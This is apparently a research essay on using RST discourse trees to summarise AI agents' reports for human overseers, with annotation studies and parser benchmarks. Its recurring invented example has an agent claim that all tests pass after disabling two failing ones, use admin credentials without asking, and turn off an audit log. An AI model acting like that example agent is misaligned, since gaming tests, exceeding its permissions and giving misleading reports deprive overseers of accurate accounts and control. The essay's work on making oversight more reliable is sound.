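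Attribution can be worse. The RST site doesn't list it as a relation, but the treebank's annotators used it for reported speech and thought, with the source as satellite and the content as nucleus. A short summary of "Analysts estimated that sales at U.S. stores declined" would keep the decline and drop the analysts, presenting an estimate as a fact. In another of the manual's examples, a company called Bolar "has denied" swapping a brand-name product for one of its own during tests. A summary that kept only the nucleus would state the accusation as fact and omit the denial. The treebank labels negative attributions separately, so a program could look for them, provided that the label is right.

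The treebank's rule also covers verbs of thinking and hoping. If an agent writes "I think the backup finished", its uncertainty is in the satellite. An overseer needs the source whenever the agent passes on something it hasn't checked, such as a supplier's statement that a patch is compatible. The manual's annotators kept "It is hoped that other Japanese would then follow the leader" as a single unit because the sentence doesn't identify who is hoping, so a vague source is, oddly, safer than a specific one. The *Annotation Guidelines for Rhetorical Structure* avoid the problem by never separating a reporting verb from what it reports. "Madison explained" then stays attached to Madison's explanation, which adds only a few words. This seems clearly the better rule for oversight.

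Dropping an Evidence satellite doesn't change the claim, so the loss matters most when the overseer can't easily check the claim and has to decide whether to trust it. The tree would be the same whether the agent supported "the migration is complete" with a full test run or with a glance at a dashboard that showed the right totals, but an overseer would care a great deal about the difference.

A writer who uses Concession has already noticed a possible problem, so concessions are a good place for an overseer to look. Some are trivial, as when an agent concedes that a successful job took three hours. The importance of others depends on the reader. In the manual's example, a woman and her husband largely gave up investing in shares after the crash of 1987, "although she still owns some Texas stock". Someone checking her for conflicts of interest would start with that stock.

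A Means satellite tells the overseer how the agent achieved something. A summary can omit the method if the overseer only needs to know whether the billing records arrived, but if the question is whether the agent stayed within its permissions, "using the admin credentials" matters more than the fact that the records were moved. A small change in the agent's phrasing can also change what the summary includes. If an agent writes, "I freed disk space by turning off the audit log," the clause about the log is a Means satellite, and a short summary will report only the freed space. If the agent writes, "I turned off the audit log to free disk space," the relation is Purpose, in which the activity is the nucleus and the goal is the satellite, so the summary will mention the audit log.

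Circumstance is the hardest of these relations to handle by rule because it covers such different material. The manual applies the label both to "As previously reported", which almost any reader could do without, and to a clause saying that a project's other major partner had backed out, in a sentence about the project being in trouble. The clause "After I disabled two that were failing" belongs with the second example, but the label doesn't distinguish it from the first.

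Even in Elaboration, the most common and least specific relation, the satellite can contain something vital. In one of the manual's examples, a newspaper correction, the nucleus states that a proposal would save a certain taxpayer $330, and the satellite adds that Friday's edition gave the savings incorrectly. An agent may well use the same form to correct a figure from an earlier report. A summary made of nuclei would then include the new figure but omit the fact that the old one was wrong, which an overseer who had already acted on the old figure would need to know.

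### Ten reasons for calling a span the nucleus

The problem so far has been that the agent's priorities differ from the overseer's. Stede raised a deeper one, that the ranking may not reflect the writer's priorities either. Trained students had drawn RST trees for 175 German newspaper commentaries, and Stede and his colleagues occasionally asked the students why they had made one span the nucleus and its neighbour the satellite. Stede compiled ten reasons from their answers and his own observations, and these fall roughly into four groups.

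| Group | Reasons for making a span the nucleus |
|---|---|
| Intention | It does more for the overall purpose of the text; its neighbour is there to support it |
| Theme | Later text takes up its content; its neighbour repeats earlier material; its neighbour digresses; its neighbour is a remark about the text itself |
| Wording | A connective marks it as the main point; a phrase such as "it is important to" stresses it; it is the main clause |
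| Theory | The definition of the relation makes it the nucleus |

Any one of these can settle a case alone, and Stede considers them largely independent. They can also conflict. He borrows an example in which a writer says that, while they felt well on Saturday, they were ill on Sunday. The Sunday clause is grammatically the main one, but it dominates only if the rest of the text is all about Sunday. If the writer goes on to describe both days, the two clauses have equal weight.

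The constructed report has the same mixture. Unit 1 outranks the test results because the agent's purpose is to report that the work is finished. Unit 2 outranks unit 3 mainly because it is a main clause. Unit 10 outranks unit 9 because RST defines Condition that way, regardless of what the agent cared about. Units 4, 7 and 10 share a score because nothing in the text ranks the three topics. The score puts these differences on one scale, so an overseer who took a low score to mean "the agent thought this was minor" would often be wrong.

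Condition is one of Stede's main examples. When someone plans to buy a red sports car if they win the lottery, the two clauses clearly differ, since one is a supposition and the other depends on it. But it is hard to see how the car is more important than the win, and the writer could go on to discuss either. Stede makes the same complaint about Purpose. When a man buys a red sports car to impress his new girlfriend, RST makes the purchase the nucleus even if the whole story is about the girlfriend. The treebank's rules depend even less on the writer, since annotators must treat the intentions of the reader and writer as irrelevant when deciding whether a span is a Circumstance.

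Annotators can sometimes get around a fixed nucleus by changing the relation. If the definition of Evaluation puts the nucleus on the wrong side for the text as a whole, they may choose a vaguer relation, such as Background, that puts it on the right side. The treebank's designers gave annotators more freedom by offering 17 relations in two versions, one with a single nucleus and one with multiple nuclei. Annotators used the multiple-nucleus versions 1,905 times and the single-nucleus versions 1,801 times. Each of those choices decides whether a clause continues up the tree or stops. Stede reports that his annotators were often unhappy with their finished trees because so many decisions could have gone the other way. The tree doesn't record which decisions those were, so an overseer reading a summary built from it can't tell when a clause is missing because of a close call.

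The objection is weaker for argumentative writing. Stede thinks that nuclei describe it quite well, since a writer who argues for a conclusion arranges the rest of the text to support it. In a narrative or a description, the relative importance of the parts is often not at issue. In his example, a description of a courtyard, the leaves of the trees keep the flowers cool, but neither the clause about the leaves nor the one about the flowers is more central to the writer's purpose. An agent's report usually mixes these kinds of text. In the constructed report, the agent argues in the first sentence that the work is done, narrates in the second, describes in the third and warns in the fourth, so the ranking has a sound basis in the first sentence and much less of one in the others.

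Stede's evidence is annotators' explanations and well-chosen examples, and he doesn't count how often the ten reasons conflict. He accepts that the reasons based on wording tend to occur together with others. If the reasons usually agree, the ranking can still work well on average, as Marcu's experiments with magazine articles suggest. But the average matters less to an overseer than the rare clause that ranks low for a reason unrelated to its importance.

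Stede proposes replacing the single tree with separate layers of annotation for grammar, for which expressions refer to the same thing, for topics, for the relations between clauses, and for the writer's intentions. Only the intentions layer ranks anything, and it may cover just part of the text. The relations layer has ten broad types and records the connectives, but it doesn't label one side of a relation as more important. An overseer could use it to find every clause that begins with "if", "because" or "after", which in the constructed report would be units 9, 6 and 3. The overseer would be less likely to find "using the admin credentials", because it has no connective. Stede concedes that annotating several layers takes more work than drawing one tree.

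### Keeping qualifiers with their claims

The ranking could perhaps be fixed with a modest repair that keeps a satellite with its nucleus whenever dropping the satellite would change or undermine the claim. Durrett, Berg-Kirkpatrick and Klein (2016), in *Learning-Based Single-Document Summarization with Compression and Anaphoricity Constraints*, describe a mechanism for this, a summariser in which one unit of text can "require" another. The parent constraint is one such rule, since the satellite requires its nucleus. Durrett and colleagues also let two units require each other, so that the program must keep both or drop both. They used this for the two halves of a clause that another clause interrupts. In the constructed report, a mutual requirement would join "some invoices will be sent twice" to the condition before it.

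Their aim was to make summaries readable, not to preserve the truth of each claim, and human judges did find the results more fluent. They say that some of their rules for shortening sentences leave the grammar intact, "though perhaps with damaged semantic content". They used RST constraints only within sentences because constraints between sentences brought no improvement. One possible reason they give is that automatic parsers are worse at finding relations between sentences. If an agent wrote "All tests pass. I disabled two that were failing", constraints within sentences could not tie the second sentence to the claim it qualifies.

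A small calculation shows the repair's effect on the constructed report, where every qualifier is in the same sentence as its claim. Suppose a program picks the set of units with the highest total score that fits within a word limit and obeys the parent constraint. The repaired version must also keep three pairs of units together: the tests with the disabling (2 and 3), the move with the credentials (4 and 5), and the invoices with their condition (9 and 10).

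| Version | Word limit | Units kept | What the overseer isn't told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 24 | 1, 2, 4, 7, 10 | That the agent disabled tests, that it used admin credentials, and that the invoice problem is conditional |
| Repaired | 24 | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8 | Anything about the tests or the invoices |
| Repaired | 45 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 10 | Why the agent used the admin credentials, and that the loading time has halved |

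At 24 words, the repaired summary distorts none of its claims, and it mentions the credentials. But the invoice warning now takes 16 words instead of six, so the program leaves it out and uses the room to add that the new loading time is "half the previous time". The unrepaired summary exaggerated the warning but did give it to the overseer. To keep all three pairs, the program needs a limit of 45 words, which is four-fifths of the report. Even after the repair, the program still chooses the summary's topics by the agent's ranking.

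The repair also depends on knowing which satellites to protect. A rule that protected every Circumstance would fill the summary with phrases like "As previously reported". A narrower rule would need finer labels, and the treebank's 78 relations include some. For example, they separate elaborations that a noun needs to make sense from those a writer could omit without loss of understanding. But finer labels are harder to apply consistently. Unit 3 could plausibly be a Circumstance, a Concession or a purely temporal clause, and the treebank's annotators had to choose one label even when two relations held at once.

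*Discourse-Aware Neural Extractive Text Summarization* enforces the dependencies between EDUs when selecting text, to keep the output grammatical, but ignores the names of the relations because people agree on them less and find them more ambiguous. Hirao and colleagues also discard the relations between larger spans when they convert the tree, since they didn't think their summaries needed them. A repair based on labels would have to restore that information and then rely on one of the less dependable parts of the analysis.

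The idea could still work with uncertain labels. Durrett and colleagues faced a similar problem with pronouns. Without special constraints, about 60% of their summaries contained a pronoun whose antecedent the program had cut. If one antecedent is probable enough, the program replaces the pronoun with a name. If not, it adds up the probabilities of the most likely antecedents and, when the total passes a threshold, forces the text containing them into the summary. The reader can then usually work out the reference even if the program couldn't. The same approach might suit qualifiers. The program would include a satellite whenever there is a fair chance that it changes the claim, with a lower threshold where a mistake would do more harm. The summaries would be longer, but an uncertain label would lead to an unnecessary clause more often than to a missing one.

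Another option is to treat the difference between nucleus and satellite as a matter of degree. *W-RST* (2021) describes a method for producing trees with numerical weights, so that a satellite can be nearly as important as its nucleus. The weights come from two tasks, summarisation and sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is favourable or unfavourable). *Better Document-level Sentiment Analysis from RST Discourse Parsing* (2015) considers a related approach that weights each unit by the relations it takes part in. Both are good precedents for fitting a tree to a particular use, but weights that help identify a favourable review won't necessarily pick out an unauthorised login. Learning weights for oversight would require many reports, along with the decisions that well-informed overseers made about them.

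### Redrawing the tree for the overseer

A more radical repair is to redraw the tree around the overseer's purpose instead of the writer's. RST mostly doesn't allow this, because it fixes which span is the nucleus in nearly every relation and lets the analyst choose only between cause and result. But Stede notes that Bateman and Rondhuis proposed in 1997 to let the analyst choose the nucleus in every relation.

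With that freedom, an overseer deciding whether to approve the migration could reverse the relevant parts of the report's tree. Unit 3 would then outrank unit 2, unit 5 would outrank unit 4, and unit 9 would outrank unit 10. If the dashboard became a satellite as well, the top-ranked units would be "After I disabled two that were failing. Using the admin credentials. If the nightly job runs before the cache is rebuilt." The original ranking left these facts out, but they are almost useless without their nuclei. According to the treebank manual, a satellite often makes no sense alone. The nucleus in an ordinary summary gives the writer's main point in a clause that can stand by itself, but here the overseer's main point is in a clause that needs its nucleus to be understood.

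Giving both members of each pair equal standing and demoting only the dashboard works better. If unit 1 also becomes a satellite, the summary reads: "All tests pass, after I disabled two that were failing. I moved the billing records using the admin credentials. If the nightly job runs before the cache is rebuilt, some invoices will be sent twice." This 35-word summary is a good basis for deciding whether to approve.

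But the ranking in this tree comes from the overseer, who decided beforehand that tests, credentials and customers' invoices matter more than loading times. The *Annotation Guidelines* define an RST analysis as "the reconstruction of the author's plan from the perspective of the reader". The new tree reconstructs the reader's plan instead, which brings the method close to what Sparck Jones called fact extraction. The original analysis is still useful, whoever does the ranking, because it shows which clauses belong together. It shows that the disabling qualifies the test results and that the nightly job limits the warning.

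One redrawn tree also won't serve every overseer. An engineer who had asked for a faster dashboard would want units 7 and 8 back. Someone investigating access to the billing system would care most about unit 6, which scored lowest in the original tree. It shows that the service account lacked permission to write to the database and that the agent used an account that had it instead of asking. The investigator could move that clause to the top only because the agent had included it.

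## Tree position and what people put in summaries

The invented billing report shows how the ranking can go wrong, but not how often it agrees with real readers. Marcu's judges rated only five magazine articles. In *Not Worth Mentioning?*, Amir Zeldes, Katherine Conhaim and Lauren Levine of Georgetown University tested tree position on 32 English documents from GUM, a corpus that already had a discourse tree for every text. The documents contain 3,779 EDUs in total and include two from each of 16 genres, among them news, fiction, courtroom transcripts, podcasts and Reddit threads.

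Each document also has five human-written summaries. An EDU's salience is the number of those summaries that mention it, from 0 to 5. Lin and Zeldes (2025) had already scored entities (the people, places and things in a text) this way in *GUM-SAGE*. Five summaries can distinguish a point that everyone includes from one that a single summariser happened to like, whereas one summary shows only whether that person included it.

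The summarisers followed the rules in *GUMSum* (Liu and Zeldes, 2023). Each summary is one sentence of at most 380 characters that could replace reading the text. It should say who took part in the events and when, where and how they happened. It should also keep to the text's wording and leave out "distracting information". The paper's example summary of a bank robbery includes the date, the number of robbers, the name of the bank and the robbers' escape in a stolen bus.

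### What counts as a mention

People rarely copy whole clauses into a summary, so the annotators needed rules for deciding when a summary mentions an EDU. In *Proposition Salience Guidelines*, Conhaim and Zeldes tell annotators to identify which parts of the document led the summariser to write each part of the summary.

An EDU is a normal match if the summary refers to the same event or statement, even when the EDU has extra detail. It is an approximate match if it prompted part of the summary but that part makes a different statement. For example, a summary might refer to worsening financial conditions in Portugal when the text says only that nobody there can afford a car any more. In a component match, the summary generalises over several EDUs. For example, one summary says that some people were disappointed by NASA's choice of sites for its retired space shuttles, while the article contains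 only individual complaints. Two EDUs are duplicates if either could have prompted the same words, as when a text calls Muhammad Ali invincible and then reports his fans saying that nobody could defeat him.

With five summaries for each of 3,779 units, the annotators had 18,895 yes-or-no judgements to make. About nine in ten answers are "no", so two annotators would often agree by chance. The researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

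| How strictly the comparison treats disagreements | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Every disagreement counts | 93.0% | 0.65 |
| Ignoring disagreements over components | 95.1% | 0.74 |
| Also ignoring those over other approximate matches | 96.0% | 0.78 |
| Also treating duplicates as interchangeable | 96.6% | 0.84 |

The annotators mostly agree about direct mentions and disagree more about generalisations. For example, one summary mentions a family, but the original text only lists its members, and the annotators chose different clauses about the mother. These disagreements add some noise to the salience scores, which limits how well any method could predict the scores.

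The annotations also support using the EDU as the unit. Most sentences contributed nothing to the summaries. Of those that did, about half appeared only in part, so a method that selects whole sentences would often include more than the summarisers wanted.

### How well position predicts salience

The researchers measured an EDU's distance from the root by counting the satellite relations between it and the root, then dividing by the greatest distance in the same document. Scores range from 0 at the root to 1 for the most deeply nested unit. Joining spans of equal importance adds nothing to the distance, unlike in Marcu's scoring.

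One of the news articles is about a sensitive document found on an Ottawa street. The clause reporting the find is at the root of the part of the tree the researchers show, and all five summaries mention it. Three include the date, and none mentions that the document went to the broadcaster CBC. Further down, two clauses have equal standing in the tree, but one appears in a single summary and the other in none.

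Across all the documents, units further from the root tend to appear in fewer summaries. The paper prints the strength of this relationship as r² = −0.287, but a square cannot be negative. If the figure is the plain correlation, r, then distance alone accounts for about 8% of the variation in salience. If it is a square with the correlation's minus sign attached, the share is 29%. The plain correlation seems likelier, because the researchers' full statistical model uses four more features and still accounts for only about 13%. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, though, and Zeldes and Lin do seem to print signed squares in their related study of entities, *What makes an entity salient in discourse?*

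The full model treats each EDU as having five chances to appear in a summary and allows for differences between documents. To measure each feature's contribution, the researchers removed the features one at a time and recorded how much worse the model became on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures fit with a penalty for complexity. Higher AIC values are worse.

| Feature removed | Rise in AIC |
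|---|---|
| Distance from the root | 802 |
| Type of relation | 532 |
| Length of the unit | 94 |
| Whether the unit is a whole sentence | 65 |
| Position in the document | 38 |

Distance from the root is clearly the strongest of the five factors. It matters far more than how early a unit appears in the document, so the tree captures more than a preference for opening lines. Relation type comes second, as the work of Louis and colleagues suggests.

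This result is somewhat circular. The analysts who drew the trees were judging which clauses were central, and *What makes an entity salient in discourse?* raises the possibility that they placed some clauses higher because those clauses contained the text's main entities. The correlation therefore partly reflects agreement between the analysts and the summary writers about what a text is about. Trees from an automatic parser might show a weaker correlation.

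### Significant but weak

Despite these results, the model is poor at identifying which individual units are salient. Its features account for 13.1% of the variation in salience (a marginal r² of 0.131), or 15.9% when the model also uses the differences between documents. When used only to predict whether each unit appears in any summary, the model is correct 73.87% of the time. Labeling every unit "not salient" would be correct 72.33% of the time, so all five features together add about 58 correct predictions across 3,779 units.

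Statistical significance measures how unlikely a pattern would be if there were no real relationship. With thousands of units, even a modest tendency easily reaches significance. Accurate prediction depends on how much the two groups overlap, and a larger sample doesn't reduce the overlap.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 units, half near the root and half far from it. Summaries mention 40% of the near units and 15% of the far ones. A gap this large would almost never arise by chance. But most units in both halves are absent from the summaries, so the best guess for any single unit is still "not salient". That guess is right 72.5% of the time, and knowing a unit's position in the tree wouldn't improve it. *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors* (2015) describes a similar problem in genetics, where researchers have found many variants with statistically significant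 links to complex diseases, but these have been disappointing for making useful predictions about patients.

Accuracy is a harsh test for a ranking, however, because a summariser only needs to put the better units above the worse ones, not classify every unit correctly. In the invented collection, choosing units at random gives a 27.5% share of salient units, and taking the half nearest the root raises it to 40%. This is why position can add almost nothing to accuracy in the GUM study and still be so useful to Marcu's program. Marcu also chose articles that he considered well written, and a conversation or a courtroom transcript may not have as clear a main point. Two documents per genre are too few to tell whether this matters.

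The selection's omissions are more worrying for an overseer. Taking the near half of the invented collection keeps half of the text but misses 75 of the 275 salient units. A summary short enough to save much reading would miss far more.

### Five summaries and one ranking

Fewer salient units appear in two summaries than in just one, and the counts keep falling, with few units appearing in all five. If about a tenth of the 18,895 judgements are positive, the thousand or so salient units each appear in slightly under two summaries on average.

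Entities follow a different pattern. Most appear in no summary, but the next largest group appears in all five. Summarisers therefore agree fairly well on who and what a text is about, but much less on which statements to include. Five people summarising the billing report would probably all mention the migration, but they might well differ over the disabled tests, the credentials and the duplicate invoices. An overseer's decision usually depends on statements like these about what the agent did and what followed.

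The length limit must cause some of the disagreement, because people have to choose what to fit into one sentence. But the strict rules probably also make the summaries more alike than they would otherwise be. *References Matter* (2025) compares human summaries in three collections, finds those from GUM the most similar to one another, and attributes this to the guidelines. It also shows that ROUGE rankings of summarisation systems can change with the choice of human summary. Hirao and colleagues used one human summary per article, so the small gaps between their methods might not hold if different people had written the summaries.

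A single ranking can capture the short core that nearly everyone includes. Below that, different readers would want different orders, but the ranking can give only one. If only one of five summarisers chose a unit, the ranking will differ from either that summariser's choice or the other four's, and better parsing can't change this. Nenkova and Passonneau's *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* starts from the idea that no single best summary exists, and its method gives facts different weights instead of treating one summary as the answer.

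Counting how many readers select each clause makes sense for finding a text's main points, but it is less suitable for oversight. If only one of five readers selects a clause about admin credentials, the clause scores 1 out of 5, even though that reader may have noticed the only problem. Including every clause that at least one of several careful readers selected might serve an overseer better, but it would make the summary longer.

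Relying on repetition causes a similar difficulty. Zeldes and Lin predicted the salience of entities much better than the later study predicted that of EDUs, and their features explained 57.5% of the variation. The most useful features were how widely an entity's mentions are spread through the document and how many there are. Entities mentioned once appear in an average of 0.13 of the five summaries, compared with nearly three for those mentioned eight or more times. Sparck Jones expected writers to repeat what matters, and in ordinary texts they evidently do, but this counts against including anything that an agent mentions only once.

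### Replacing the two-way label with weights

The ranking's weak fit may be partly due to the crude choice between nucleus and satellite. *W-RST* (Huber, Xiao and Carenini, 2021) replaces it with two weights that add up to 1, so two neighbouring spans might get 0.56 and 0.44.

The summarisation weights came from a neural network trained to choose EDUs from news articles. Its attention values measure how much it draws on one EDU when it processes another. If it draws heavily on the left-hand span when processing the right-hand one, the left-hand span gets a high weight. For sentiment, a network learned to predict the ratings of Yelp reviews, and the weights came from how much attention it gave each part of a review.

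To turn the weighted tree into a summary, the researchers changed Marcu's formula so that an EDU's score includes the weights of all the spans that contain it. A satellite slightly less important than its nucleus then has a slightly lower score, whereas the original formula would stop its promotion.

They compared the weights with ordinary nucleus and satellite labels made from the same trees. If two weights differed by less than a chosen threshold, both spans became nuclei. Otherwise, the heavier span became the nucleus and the lighter one the satellite. They tried 11 thresholds and also tested trees from a parser trained on the hand-drawn trees of the RST Discourse Treebank.

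| Trees | Accuracy on sentiment | Summary score (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way labels, worst to best threshold | 53.8% to 55.3% | 26.9 to 29.8 |
| Learned weights | 54.8% | 29.7 |
| Parser trained on hand-drawn trees | 44.8% | 34.2 |

The weights did about as well as the best threshold on summaries and slightly worse on sentiment. Their main advantage is that they avoid the need to choose a threshold, since the best one differed between the two tasks. The labels worked best at fairly high thresholds, which leave many pairs as equals, so forcing a choice between close neighbours seems to hurt performance. The parser was much better on news summaries and much worse on reviews, probably because it was trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles.

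The weights also partly reflect uncertainty about which span is the nucleus, which an ordinary tree doesn't show. Two analysts had independently annotated 53 of the treebank's articles, and where they joined the same spans, they disagreed about the nucleus in 215 of 1,354 cases. In the summarisation trees, the left-hand span outweighed the right by an average of 0.71 where both analysts had made it the sole nucleus, 0.60 where one had called the spans equal, and 0.57 where both had. An overseer could treat a small gap as a rough warning that leaving out a clause was a close call.

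But the left-hand span also led by 0.62 where both analysts had chosen the right-hand span as the nucleus. The network was trained on news, where the important material comes first, and it gave openings more weight even when the text was arranged differently. Weights learned from reviews tended to favour later spans, and the researchers suggest that this is because reviews build towards their most important points. Weights learned from news would therefore suit the billing report poorly, since it opens with the agent's success and ends with its warning.

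### Summaries for a general reader

The GUM scores and the news summaries both measure agreement with a general account of what a text says. This is an easier target than oversight because summarisers and the analysts who draw trees both look for the text's main message.

The GUM rules might help the overseer, since they tell summarisers to include how events happened if there is room. A summariser could then include "using the admin credentials". But the rules also exclude distracting information, and a summariser with no decision in mind has no particular reason to think the credentials matter. Zeldes and Lin also found that clauses in the group of relations that includes concessions contain fewer salient entities than average. Human summarisers therefore tend to leave out the same kind of clause that a nucleus-based ranking demotes, and a program that matched human summarisers perfectly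 would too.

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of how the importance of information depends on the reader's work. The researchers had language models summarise medical trial abstracts at several lengths and checked which questions a reader could still answer from the shorter versions. They also asked three physicians to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. All three gave a 5 to the question about statistically significant results, and one said this was the main outcome physicians look for. The question scored only 2.5 on the same scale when its importance was measured from the models' summaries.

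Experts don't always agree with each other either. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for the medical trials, but only 0.16 for discussion sections in astrophysics. The researchers attribute some of the variation to the raters' personal interests. Overseers with different responsibilities would probably differ at least as much, so a model of what people generally find salient would still need to account for which overseer the summary is for.

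## Building the tree automatically

Nobody will draw a discourse tree by hand for every report an agent writes, so an overseer's summary would depend on a parser, a program that builds the tree. *DMRST* (2021) describes a parser that later studies build on. It divides the work into the same four tasks a human analyst faces, starting with segmentation, which splits the text into EDUs.

### Shift and reduce

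Many parsers build the tree from the bottom up with two actions. A shift moves the next EDU from the text onto a stack. A reduce joins the top two items on the stack into one span and labels the nucleus and the relation. The first sentence of the billing report has three EDUs: "The migration is complete" (1), "and all tests pass" (2) and "now that I have disabled two that were failing" (3).

| Step | Action | Stack afterwards |
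|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shift | 1 |
| 2 | Shift | 1, 2 |
| 3 | Shift | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | Reduce: Circumstance, with 2 as nucleus | 1, 2–3 |
| 5 | Reduce: Evidence, with 1 as nucleus | 1–3 |

The first two steps must be shifts, because a reduce needs two items. At step 3, the parser could have joined units 1 and 2 immediately. Unit 3 would then have attached to the pair, and a rule that kept qualifiers with their claims would have tied the disabled tests to the migration instead of to the test results.

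A text of *n* EDUs always takes *n* shifts and *n* − 1 reduces, but their order can vary. The ten EDUs of the whole report allow 4,862 different binary trees, or about 96 million if each join can have its nucleus on the left, the right or both sides. Parsers usually take whichever action looks best at each step and never go back. In *Worth Their Weights?*, Gessler and Zeldes (2026) let some of their parsers keep six candidate sequences open at once, and the scores rose by two points at most.

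### Scoring a tree

The usual scores compare the parser's joins with those in a human analyst's tree. *eRST* (2024) treats each join as a decision about span, nucleus and relation. The span score counts the joins that cover the right stretch of text. The nuclearity score requires the right span and nucleus, the relation score requires the right span and relation, and the full score requires all three.

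An older version of these scores, RST-Parseval, also counts single EDUs as spans. A parser that starts from the correct EDUs gets all of those right automatically, so a span score of *x* on the stricter scale becomes roughly (100 + *x*)/2 on the older one. In *Top-down Discourse Parsing via Sequence Labelling*, Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021) report that the same parser scores 73.1 on the stricter scale and 86.6 on the older one.

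### Parsers in October 2026

Gessler and Zeldes compared small models that classify possible joins, larger language models trained to write out the shifts and reduces, and very large models only prompted with five worked examples. They used the *Wall Street Journal* articles of the RST Discourse Treebank and the 16 genres of GUM. The table gives results from raw text on the stricter scale and the agreement between human annotators that Koto and colleagues report for the news corpus.

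| Parser | Corpus | Segmentation | Span | Nuclearity | Relation | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMRST, 400 million parameters, trained | News | 96.7 | 75.2 | 64.6 | 54.3 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion, trained | News | 98.2 | 76.7 | 66.4 | 56.4 | 55.1 |
| Qwen 3.5, 397 billion, prompted | News | 89.4 | 54.4 | 33.5 | 30.2 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.6 trillion, prompted | News | 66.3 | 46.3 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 28.2 |
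| Human annotators | News | – | 78.7 | 66.8 | 57.1 | 55.0 |
| DMRST, 400 million, trained | 16 genres | 94.7 | 72.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 | 46.5 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion, trained | 16 genres | 95.7 | 68.2 | 54.3 | 44.0 | 43.9 |
| Qwen 3.5, 397 billion, prompted | 16 genres | 84.7 | 48.4 | 27.1 | 17.5 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.6 trillion, prompted | 16 genres | 60.2 | 40.4 | 28.4 | 19.8 | 19.4 |

On news, the trained parsers agree with the treebank about as well as people agree with each other, but two people agree on the span, nucleus and relation together for only 55% of joins. The relation scores for GUM and the news corpus aren't comparable, because the parsers chose among 32 relations for GUM and only 18 for the news.

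The prompted models did much worse despite their size. DeepSeek failed to produce a well-formed tree for 9 of the 38 news articles and 14 of the 32 other documents, and each failure scored zero. The researchers forced Qwen's output to be well formed, but its nuclearity score was still low. The strongest closed models might do better, because the researchers preferred models with downloadable weights so that others could repeat the work. Even so, an overseer shouldn't assume that a capable chatbot will produce a good tree on request.

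Segmentation is the easiest task. *Discourse Structure in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2017) reports human agreement of 98.3 on it, and the best parsers score almost exactly the same on news. The remaining errors are mostly at boundaries inside sentences with no punctuation before them. In the news articles, the small parsers find about 93% of these boundaries and the large trained ones find 97% or more. Missing one can be harmless or even useful for an overseer. If a parser doesn't separate "I moved the billing records" from "using the admin credentials", a summary has to keep both or drop both.

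*RAG-RST* (Sediqin and Argamon, 2026) labels nuclei and relations without further training of the language model. Its parser chooses between shift and reduce in the ordinary way. At each reduce, it looks up the 50 most similar pairs of spans in GUM, where human annotators have already labelled the nucleus and relation, and gives them as examples to a small language model, LLaMA-3, which labels the new pair. On a development set, the examples raised LLaMA-3's score for nuclearity from 79.4 to 84.6 and for relations from 73.8 to 78.8. Using more than 50 examples made the labels slightly worse.

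For whole trees, Sediqin and Argamon report 89.2 for span, 79.1 for nuclearity, 71.1 for relation and 67.4 for the full score. They describe these as RST-Parseval scores, and on that older scale their lead over Koto and colleagues' parser is 2.6 points for span, 5.4 for nuclearity and 9.6 for relation, where retrieved examples might be expected to help. Their own comparison suggests a 16-point lead for span because it uses the parser's score of 73.1 on the stricter scale. The method could suit oversight, because someone could add labelled pairs from agents' reports to the collection without retraining the model.

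### Errors near the root

An average over all joins doesn't show where the errors are. Gessler and Zeldes gave their parsers the correct EDUs, grouped the human analysts' spans by the number of EDUs they contained, and measured how many in each group the parsers found.

| EDUs in the span | 2 | 3–4 | 5–8 | 9–16 | 17–32 | 33 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMRST, news | 92.7% | 85.8% | 70.7% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 29.1% |
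| DMRST, 16 genres | 89.6% | 80.6% | 71.4% | 61.8% | 52.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen 3.6, 27 billion, news | 93.2% | 86.0% | 72.8% | 53.8% | 44.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen 3.6, 27 billion, 16 genres | 90.9% | 83.0% | 68.2% | 51.3% | 47.3% | 30.0% |

In the news articles, 63% of the spans contain four EDUs or fewer, so the average mostly reflects the easy joins. The wide spans are few, but they are near the root and largely determine the ranking.

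The billing report shows why. Suppose we rank its clauses by the number of satellite relations between each clause and the root, as in the GUM study of summaries. The report's ten EDUs need nine joins. Each of the three faulty trees below has the right spans but the wrong nucleus in one join, so all three score eight out of nine on nuclearity.

| Tree | No satellite relations | One | Two | Three |
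|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 2, 4, 7, 10 | 3, 5, 8, 9 | 6 |
| Units 7 and 8 swap roles | 1 | 2, 4, 8, 10 | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 |
| Units 7–10 become a satellite of 4–6 | 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5, 7, 10 | 6, 8, 9 |
| Units 1–3 become a satellite of 4–10 | 4, 7, 10 | 1, 5, 8, 9 | 2, 6 | 3 |

The first error is next to the leaves and swaps only the loading time and the remark that this time has halved. The second demotes a branch of four clauses, including the warning that some invoices will be sent twice, which falls below "all tests pass". The third is at the root and moves every clause in the report. The clause about the disabled tests, already ranked low, drops to last.

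The second error is also likely. When Koto and colleagues' parser found the correct span and the human tree had two nuclei, it made the right-hand span a satellite 18% of the time. The researchers attribute this mainly to the training data, in which 61% of joins have the nucleus on the left and only 23% have two nuclei. A parser with this bias would rank the later items in a list of equally important points too low. In an agent's report, those items could include warnings, which often come at the end.

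Errors in choosing spans can also spread. Koto and colleagues' parser works from the top down, splitting the text in two and then each part, so a bad first split affects everything beneath it. They therefore penalized mistakes on longer stretches of text more heavily during training, which added about one point to the full score. Accuracy still fell with length. An early version of the parser scored 72.0 for nuclearity on articles of up to 50 EDUs, but 53.9 on those of more than 150. Only three articles were that long, but the table of spans suggests the same trend.

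The parser also relied on paragraph breaks. Without them, its span score dropped from 73.1 to 67.3. An agent that writes its report as one long block would give the parser no paragraph breaks to use.

### Other kinds of text

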